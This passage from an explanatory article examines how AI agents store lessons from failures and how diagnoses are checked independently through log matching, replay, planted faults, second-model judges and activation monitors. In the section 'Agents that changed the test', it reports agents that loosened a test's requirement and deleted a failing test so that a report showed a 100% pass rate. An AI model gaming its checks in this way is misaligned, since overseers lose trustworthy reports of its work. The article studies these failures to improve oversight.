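The lesson's accuracy seemed to matter little. Retries succeeded 37.6% of the time when the lesson listed a correct file first and 34.8% of the time otherwise. But the right file was usually easy to find, and Ye and colleagues didn't check whether the lessons gave the right cause. The lessons had one advantage over the full record. Only 3 of the 67 successful repairs made with a lesson failed other tests that the official repair passes, compared with 11 of the 71 made with the record.

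Other experiments show that the content of a lesson does matter. *SRPO* (2026) reports that reflections taken from unrelated mathematics problems helped no more than having none. Wang and colleagues tested prepared rules on 30 tasks involving everyday apps. The agent succeeded on 12 tasks (40%) with correct rules, 6 (20%) with incorrect rules and 7 (23%) with none, so the correct rules helped much more than the incorrect ones hurt. This fits the BenchTrace finding that agents avoided a mistake more often after a correct diagnosis.

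Getting the agent to stop repeating itself helps mainly when it is retrying the same task. When the agent applies a stored lesson to a different task, it has no such repetition to break, so the lesson's value depends more on whether its advice is right.

### Keeping a lesson provisional

An agent can store a diagnosis in memory without marking it as settled. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, recommends recording when a memory was created, what evidence supported it, whether that evidence is still valid and whether later observations have replaced it. The export agent's lesson might then look like this:

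| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The time filter may not be the cause of the missing rows |
| Evidence | Log of one rerun with the filter off, which produced a short file; connection not checked |
| Scope | This customer table and the current version of the export job |
| Status | Suspected, after one test |
| Expiry | In 30 days, or as soon as anyone changes the job |
| Retest | At the next short export, turn the filter off and confirm that the connection stays open |

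The last entry matters most when the lesson is to avoid something, because the agent won't otherwise collect any contrary evidence. A retest may take one rerun, while a false lesson could misdirect every later investigation. The link to evidence lets a reader notice the dropped connection, but it doesn't guarantee that the evidence is representative.

A system can easily lose these fields when it merges similar lessons. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes software that silently dropped the count of how many observations supported each lesson. An early version of that count was also wrong, because it included an observation twice if it appeared twice in the model's output. The developers now check automatically that merging preserves the total. The export agent's two lessons both rest on a single faulty test, so merging them should not make that test count as two observations.

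A lesson can link to the correct evidence and still be out of date. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) examines memories whose original source has been replaced. The link still leads to the original, so the agent will learn about the replacement only if it makes the effort to check. An expiry date at least prompts it to check.

Scope works best as a strict requirement for using a stored lesson. *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026) describes a phone-testing agent that treats stored lessons as suggestions and lets the current screen override them. The agent chooses lessons by a score that weights scope at 0.4, similarity at 0.4 and recency at 0.2. A recent, very similar lesson that is out of scope can score 0.6, more than an old lesson that is fully in scope but only slightly similar. A harness can avoid this by excluding out-of-scope lessons before it ranks the rest.

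### Testing lessons before storing them

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, built a system that tests each lesson before saving it. A candidate lesson must state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect and how to check for that effect. The system then compares the agent's performance with and without the lesson on three sets of cases:

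- 8 in which the lesson should help
- 16 designed to show whether it applies too broadly
- 16 that the agent can already solve

The system saves the lesson only if it helps in the first set and does very little harm in the others. If a useful lesson fails only in certain situations, the system can narrow the lesson's scope once and test it again. After saving a lesson, the system records violations and stops using the lesson if it accumulates too many.

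In one run, the system saved 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected 101 that had helped enough in the first set of cases but failed in about 23% of the cases designed to expose overly broad lessons. A successful retry alone would have been a poor reason to save them. When the researchers removed the cases designed to expose overly broad lessons, the share of saved lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and success on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. When a language model judged the lessons in place of the tests, success on WebArena was 36.7%.

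This kind of testing requires tasks that the agent can repeat and a reliable way to score them. Testing up to three candidates on 40 cases each, with and without the lesson, can take 240 runs. A lesson that does harm in 10% of cases still has a 19% chance of passing 16 cases without a failure (0.9¹⁶). The tests also measure usefulness, so a lesson to fill a short export with rows from another day's file would pass if the checker only counted rows.

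Another option is not to store lessons. Wang and colleagues designed a system that keeps the records of past runs, writes new guidance from them when a task calls for it, and then discards the guidance. Discarding the guidance worked better than storing it for later use, for both models tested on both benchmarks. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout's success rate was 54.7% when guidance was discarded and 26.7% when it was stored. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%. False conclusions can still influence later guidance through the recorded runs, but the agent no longer reads them as established rules.

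Screening the lessons with another model produced mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened lessons before an ordinary memory stored them, the success rate on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened lessons to the system that normally discards its guidance reduced the success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. If rereading its logs is practical, an agent may do better to keep the evidence and diagnose each new failure from scratch.

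## What makes a check independent

Suppose the export agent has traced its 600 missing customers to the postcode filter it copied from an old script. Before changing the job, the developer shows this explanation to a second copy of the same model, and the copy agrees. This agreement adds hardly any evidence, because the copy read only what the agent had written.

### Three conditions

An independent check of a diagnosis meets three conditions.

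1. The agent that made the diagnosis did not write the evidence.
2. The agent cannot alter the test.
3. The result could go against the diagnosis.

For example, the harness could pick 20 of the missing customers and record the stage of the job at which each one disappears. The agent writes none of those records and can't edit them. If the customers got past the filter and disappeared later, the diagnosis would be wrong. The agent may still propose this check, because the check's independence depends on where the evidence comes from.

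Other supposed checks are harder to classify.

| Supposed check | Did someone else write the evidence? | Is the test out of the agent's reach? | Could the result go against the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rereads its own reasoning | No | No | Yes, but it seldom does |
| A second copy of the model agrees | Only if the copy reads the log | Yes | Yes, but the copies share many errors |
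| The agent writes a test | Yes, if the harness runs it | Only if the agent can't edit it afterwards | That depends on the test |
| A person reads only the agent's summary | No | Yes | Only if the summary contradicts itself |

Rereading is a weak check even for mistakes the model can recognize. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that put the same wrong statement in different places in a model's context. Models explicitly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared as their own thought.

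A second copy of the same model should at least read the log without seeing the first diagnosis. Even then, the two copies may agree only because they are similar. In a benchmark described below, GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice and chose the same step 74% of the time, while pairs of different models agreed 62% of the time.

A test that an agent writes can repeat the misunderstanding behind its mistake. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forms hypotheses from a sample of runs and then tests them on all the runs. One finding covers 112 runs in which agents used Python on expert-level academic questions and answered wrongly. In 94 of them, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. The cross-checks in 19 runs all missed this kind of error because they started from the same wrong model. This doesn't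 show that cross-checks are useless, since runs in which one caught the error may have ended in correct answers and so been left out of the 112.

A person who reads only the agent's summary sees only what the agent chose to show them, however good their judgement is. They need the log entries the summary cites, and preferably a few they pick themselves.

### Agents that changed the test

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes a team of agents that controlled its own tests. The team chose features of a large web application, wrote tests for them, ran the tests and repaired any that failed. Over 126 days it produced 300 reports covering ten families of tests.

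In seven of the ten families, every remaining test eventually passed. But in one of the seven, the agents had rewritten a test that required a value to equal 5 so that it accepted almost any value other than zero or nothing. In another, the agents deleted a test that kept failing, and the final report showed a pass rate of 100%. Counting these two families as failures lowers the success rate from 70% to 50%.

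The agents may not have intended to deceive anyone. They could see whether a test passed but not what its author had meant it to protect. They also needed permission to edit tests, because a failing test is sometimes out of date. Lee therefore recommends human approval for any change that weakens a test's requirements or reduces the number of tests. Software can flag both kinds of change. The study covers one system and Lee alone classified the results, so it shows that such changes happen but not how common they are.

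An agent that can edit the check on its own diagnosis can make almost any repair look successful. The export agent could widen the row-count tolerance from 50 to 700, and the short file would pass. A repair job needs write access to the export code but not to the row-count check, so the harness can make the check read-only.

### What each kind of check can settle

An independent check can still test something other than what the developer asked about. The table shows how seven kinds of check apply to the export.

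| Check | A claim it can settle | A claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching claims to the log | The agent reran the job without the filter and got 10,000 rows | Whether the filter was the only cause |
| Replaying the run with one step changed | A different query would have rescued this run | Whether the agent often makes this mistake |
| Planting a known fault | The agent can recognize a faulty filter | Whether the filter is at fault today |
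| New tasks with the suspected trigger | The agent often copies filters from old scripts | Why the original run failed |
| Asking a different model | Another reader of the log reaches the same conclusion | Whether both readers are wrong |
| Asking a human expert | A careful engineer would have tested the filter | Whether the test would have changed the outcome |
| Measuring the model's internals | The model's activations were unusual for a successful run | What caused the mistake |

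The independent check that usually takes the least work is comparing an agent's claims with its log. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose storing each claim as a separate record, linked to the exact evidence for it and to the result of any verification. In their example, an agent reports that a new method improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment's log shows a smaller improvement or none. A checker compares the two and marks the claim as unsupported. Because the system can only add records, a later correction doesn't erase the original claim. The proposal would not catch a false explanation of a correctly reported number.

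### Replaying a run with one step changed

An earlier section defined the decisive error by imagining a run with one mistake corrected. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) turns this idea into a benchmark of 62 failures by agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. A model reads a failed run, names a step and proposes one replacement action.

1. The harness restores the simulated office to its state just before that step.
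2. It carries out the replacement action, then lets the original agent finish the task on its own. It does this five times.
3. As a control, it does the same five times with the agent's original action.

The score is the difference between the two success rates:

Causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

A control is necessary because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs from random steps and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. The 13 models they tested scored between 32.3 and 51.3 percentage points, and none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

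In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the checker rejected its email to the customer. The table shows how the 13 models' diagnoses fared.

| Proposed correction | Models that proposed it | Successes after the correction | Successes after the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a certain order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
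| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last result clearly goes against the diagnosis, since the original refund was evidently fine and changing it ruined the run. But corrections at two different steps both helped, and Canale and Soulis point out that a repair can work without fixing the root cause. If an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could rescue the run.

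One rerun is not enough to check a diagnosis. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures on web tasks in *Repair or Resample?*. When they reran a whole task without changing anything, the same failure recurred 68% of the time. Holding the early part of the run fixed raised this to 81%, so about one replay in five still ended differently. A single correction at a suspicious step repaired 20.2% of the failures. Up to three fresh attempts repaired at most 6.9%, even when the agents reflected or received a critic's advice.

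A failed correction can also be hard to interpret. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested each diagnosis by correcting the suspected step and running the rest of the task three times. They counted a diagnosis as validated if at least two reruns succeeded, and as refuted if fewer than two succeeded and at least two had followed the correction without significant progress. Of 234 corrections on three sets of tasks, 49 validated the diagnosis, 16 partly validated it, 46 refuted it and 123 were inconclusive.

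Many tests of the diagnoses were inconclusive because the agent couldn't carry out the correction. One agent, told to jump to the bottom of a web page, had no tool for this and scrolled down one screen instead. After Ma and colleagues added tools for scrolling and reading PDFs, their method solved three cases that had been inconclusive. Their validation rule doesn't compare corrected reruns with unchanged ones, so some successes may have been luck. Some refuted diagnoses may also have been right but paired with the wrong remedy.

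According to one refuted diagnosis, an agent failed because it couldn't find a data file. Ma and colleagues replayed the run and told the agent to open the file, and it did so and still failed. They could have rejected the diagnosis from the log alone, because the agent had already opened the file in the original run.

Replay can also measure an agent's chance of success from each point in a run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for failed programming runs and compared the results with the steps that four frontier models had named as mistakes. The chance of success didn't drop at 66% of the named steps, and only 7 of 188 answers identified the decisive step. This is strong evidence that models often name the wrong step, but the measure can miss mistakes that an agent makes on every run. If the export agent copies the postcode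 filter on every rerun, its chance of success is already close to zero before it copies the filter, so the measure finds no drop.

Some failures have no step at which the task became impossible. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed failed customer-service runs to find the action after which the goal could no longer be reached. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible.

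### Planting a known fault

Replay tests a particular diagnosis, while a planted fault tests whoever makes the diagnosis, because the tester created the fault and so knows the right answer. According to Jin and colleagues, Who&When Pro, the benchmark of inserted failures, keeps a planted fault only if it turns a successful run into a failed one. Without that rule, some of the faults would be harmless, and a model would lose points for ignoring them.

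The tester also needs cases without the fault. Suppose a developer breaks the filter in 20 copies of the export job and breaks the duplicate removal in 20 others. The agent blames the filter in 18 of the first group and 6 of the second. If these two faults were equally likely, and the only possible, causes of today's short file, and the agent blames the filter, the probability that it is right is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. A tester who saw only the first group, where the agent was right 90% of the time, would have thought it more reliable.

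Shen and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave models successful runs to examine. The newest models reported mistakes in 8 of 10 runs in one set and all 10 in another. Some of these may have been real mistakes from which the agent recovered, but if a model reports mistakes in nearly every successful run, its report of a mistake in a failed run provides little evidence.

### ProbeAgent: testing an explanation on new tasks

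To find out whether an agent has a habit, you have to test it on new tasks. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this. The system collects failures, explains them, tests some of the explanations on new tasks and groups failures with similar causes. It relies on three definitions.

- A **probe** is a test that an agent can run, with an environment, an instruction, a checker and a reference solution.
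- A **failure explanation** names the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it occurred, the condition that triggered it and the action that would have corrected it.
- A **sibling** is a new probe that keeps the suspected trigger but changes details such as the subject, data, tools or output format.

For example, an agent analyses a CSV file but stops without saving the required report. The suspected trigger is having to deliver a file after a calculation. A sibling task with the same requirement might ask the agent to query a database and save the answer as JSON.

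Faulty probes would make the results meaningless, so each one must pass three checks. The reference solution must succeed and doing nothing must fail. The checker's requirements must be open to inspection. A separate agent that can read the probe but not change it also looks for problems such as shortcuts and missing instructions. In 1,451 rounds of building, 349 candidates failed when ProbeAgent ran them, and the reviewing agent rejected another 638 that had passed that check. The most common defect was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work.

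ProbeAgent then runs the original agent on the siblings, usually three times each, and a model judges whether the same error occurs. A sibling counts if the error occurs at least once. The researchers tested 22 combinations of model and harness. Of the 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached this stage within the budget.

| Siblings tested | Siblings in which the error recurred | Verdict | Explanations |
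|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | None | Specific to the task | 48 |
| At least 3 | Some, but fewer than two thirds | Weak recurrence | 26 |
| At least 3 | At least two thirds | Agent behaviour | 20 |
| Fewer than 3 | Any number | Unverified | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half described an error that never recurred, and 21% met the standard for a recurring habit. If an error doesn't recur, that is evidence against a general habit, but it doesn't refute the explanation of the original run. The export agent may have copied the postcode filter because the old script happened to use the same table name, and that explanation could be true even if the agent never makes the mistake again.

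Recurrence doesn't prove an explanation either. All the siblings contain the suspected trigger, so an agent that forgets to save files whatever the task would fail them just as often. Testing siblings without the trigger would show whether the trigger matters. Chance can also affect the verdicts. If an agent makes an error at random in one attempt out of five, a test with three siblings and three attempts at each would label the error agent behaviour 48% of the time and specific to the task 13% of the time.

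GPT-5.6 Sol, not the failed agents, wrote ProbeAgent's explanations after reading the runs, so these results don't measure self-diagnosis. It was also one of the models tested, so in a few cases it may have explained a failure by another copy of itself. The same model built and reviewed the probes, and it missed some defects. When the researchers audited 20 environments by hand, one had a wrong expected answer, and six had either a wrong answer or an ambiguous output format.

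ProbeAgent sorted 1,244 failures into 565 groups by cause and wrote usable descriptions for 536 of the groups. Two people judged the descriptions of 30 failures. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of similar descriptions taken from other groups. The descriptions therefore seem reasonably accurate, but 361 groups contain only one failure, so most groups don't yet show a pattern.

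### What a second model adds

Asking another model is much easier than building new tasks, but its opinion is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. In the planted-fault example, the agent's diagnosis had a 75% chance of being right. Suppose a second model also blames the filter, as it would in 90% of the cases where the agent is right.

| How often the second model repeats the agent's mistake | Probability that the filter is at fault |
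|---|---|
| 30% | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.75 |

In the last row, the second model agrees with the agent just as readily when the agent is wrong, so its agreement adds nothing.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among models that judged which of two responses was better. They estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth from the number of judges n and the average correlation ρ between their errors:

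Effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91–93% of one set of responses correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were therefore equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Ten judges, created by prompting each of five smaller open models in two ways, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

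A weaker judge can contribute independent evidence and still make a panel's verdict worse. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the smaller models. Adding five small-model judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

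Other studies found similar overlaps. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. A model that would have copied the postcode filter itself may likewise fail to flag it.

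These experiments concern judgements of answers, not diagnoses of failed runs. Models often disagree on those diagnoses. In Shen and colleagues' study, models from different families named the same step in only 21 of 57 cases. The best judge in *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5, identified the annotated step in 45% of runs, and newer models still missed about half.

Agreement between models still helps somewhat in deciding what to test first. In Canale and Soulis' benchmark, corrections at the step most often named by other models had an average effect of 48.1 points, versus 30.5 elsewhere. But agreement is a poor substitute for running the correction. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, yet only tied for seventh in actual repairs.

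### Human experts and internal measurements

People and internal measurements can expose errors that model judges share, though both have weaknesses. An expert can say what a careful agent should have done, which logs don't record. But when Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the human-labelled runs in Who&When, they considered 14 of the labels uncertain, and in 7 of those they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels they considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones. Luan and colleagues had three people label each failure independently, and all three chose the same point for 74% of the failures.

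Naagarajan and Streif's monitor records the model's activations before each step and measures how far they are from the average in successful runs. A randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one 79% of the time, compared with 55% for a measure based on the text of the run. When they asked a language model to judge the runs, it called 99% of them failures.

Such a monitor can help select runs to examine but doesn't identify what went wrong. It also raises many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of runs fail, and the monitor flags half of those and 10% of successful runs. Only about 9% of flagged runs would then be failures.

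### Cost and the regress objection

Some of these checks take much more work than others. Comparing a reported row count with the log takes almost none, while Canale and Soulis needed ten partial reruns for each diagnosis. In 16 of its 22 configurations, ProbeAgent used 365 million input tokens just to run the agents it was testing. The earlier rule for when to check also applies here, so it makes sense to start with the log.

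One can also object in principle that if a diagnosis needs a check, the check seems to need another, and so on without end. A replay can mislead if the state is restored inaccurately, a planted fault may be unrealistic, and the model judge described in an earlier section accepted many claims that a human found unsupported.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent's test environment at 24 points and confirmed that the restored copies were identical to the saved states. Five copies of each state then behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every difference.

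The five copies agreed because they shared the same omission, so adding a sixth would not have helped. Comparing them with the original run exposed the error. That comparison was no more sophisticated than the replay, but the omission couldn't have affected the original run. A second check can therefore be useful even if it is no better than the first, as long as it is likely to go wrong for different reasons.

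If a false diagnosis has a 20% chance of passing each of two checks, it has a 4% chance of passing both when the checks' errors are independent. If both checks depend on the same faulty row counter, the chance could be close to 20%. The developer can look for a shared weakness by asking which single fault would let a false diagnosis pass every check. For the export, that might be a counter that includes blank rows. Looking up several missing customers by name in the finished file would reveal it.
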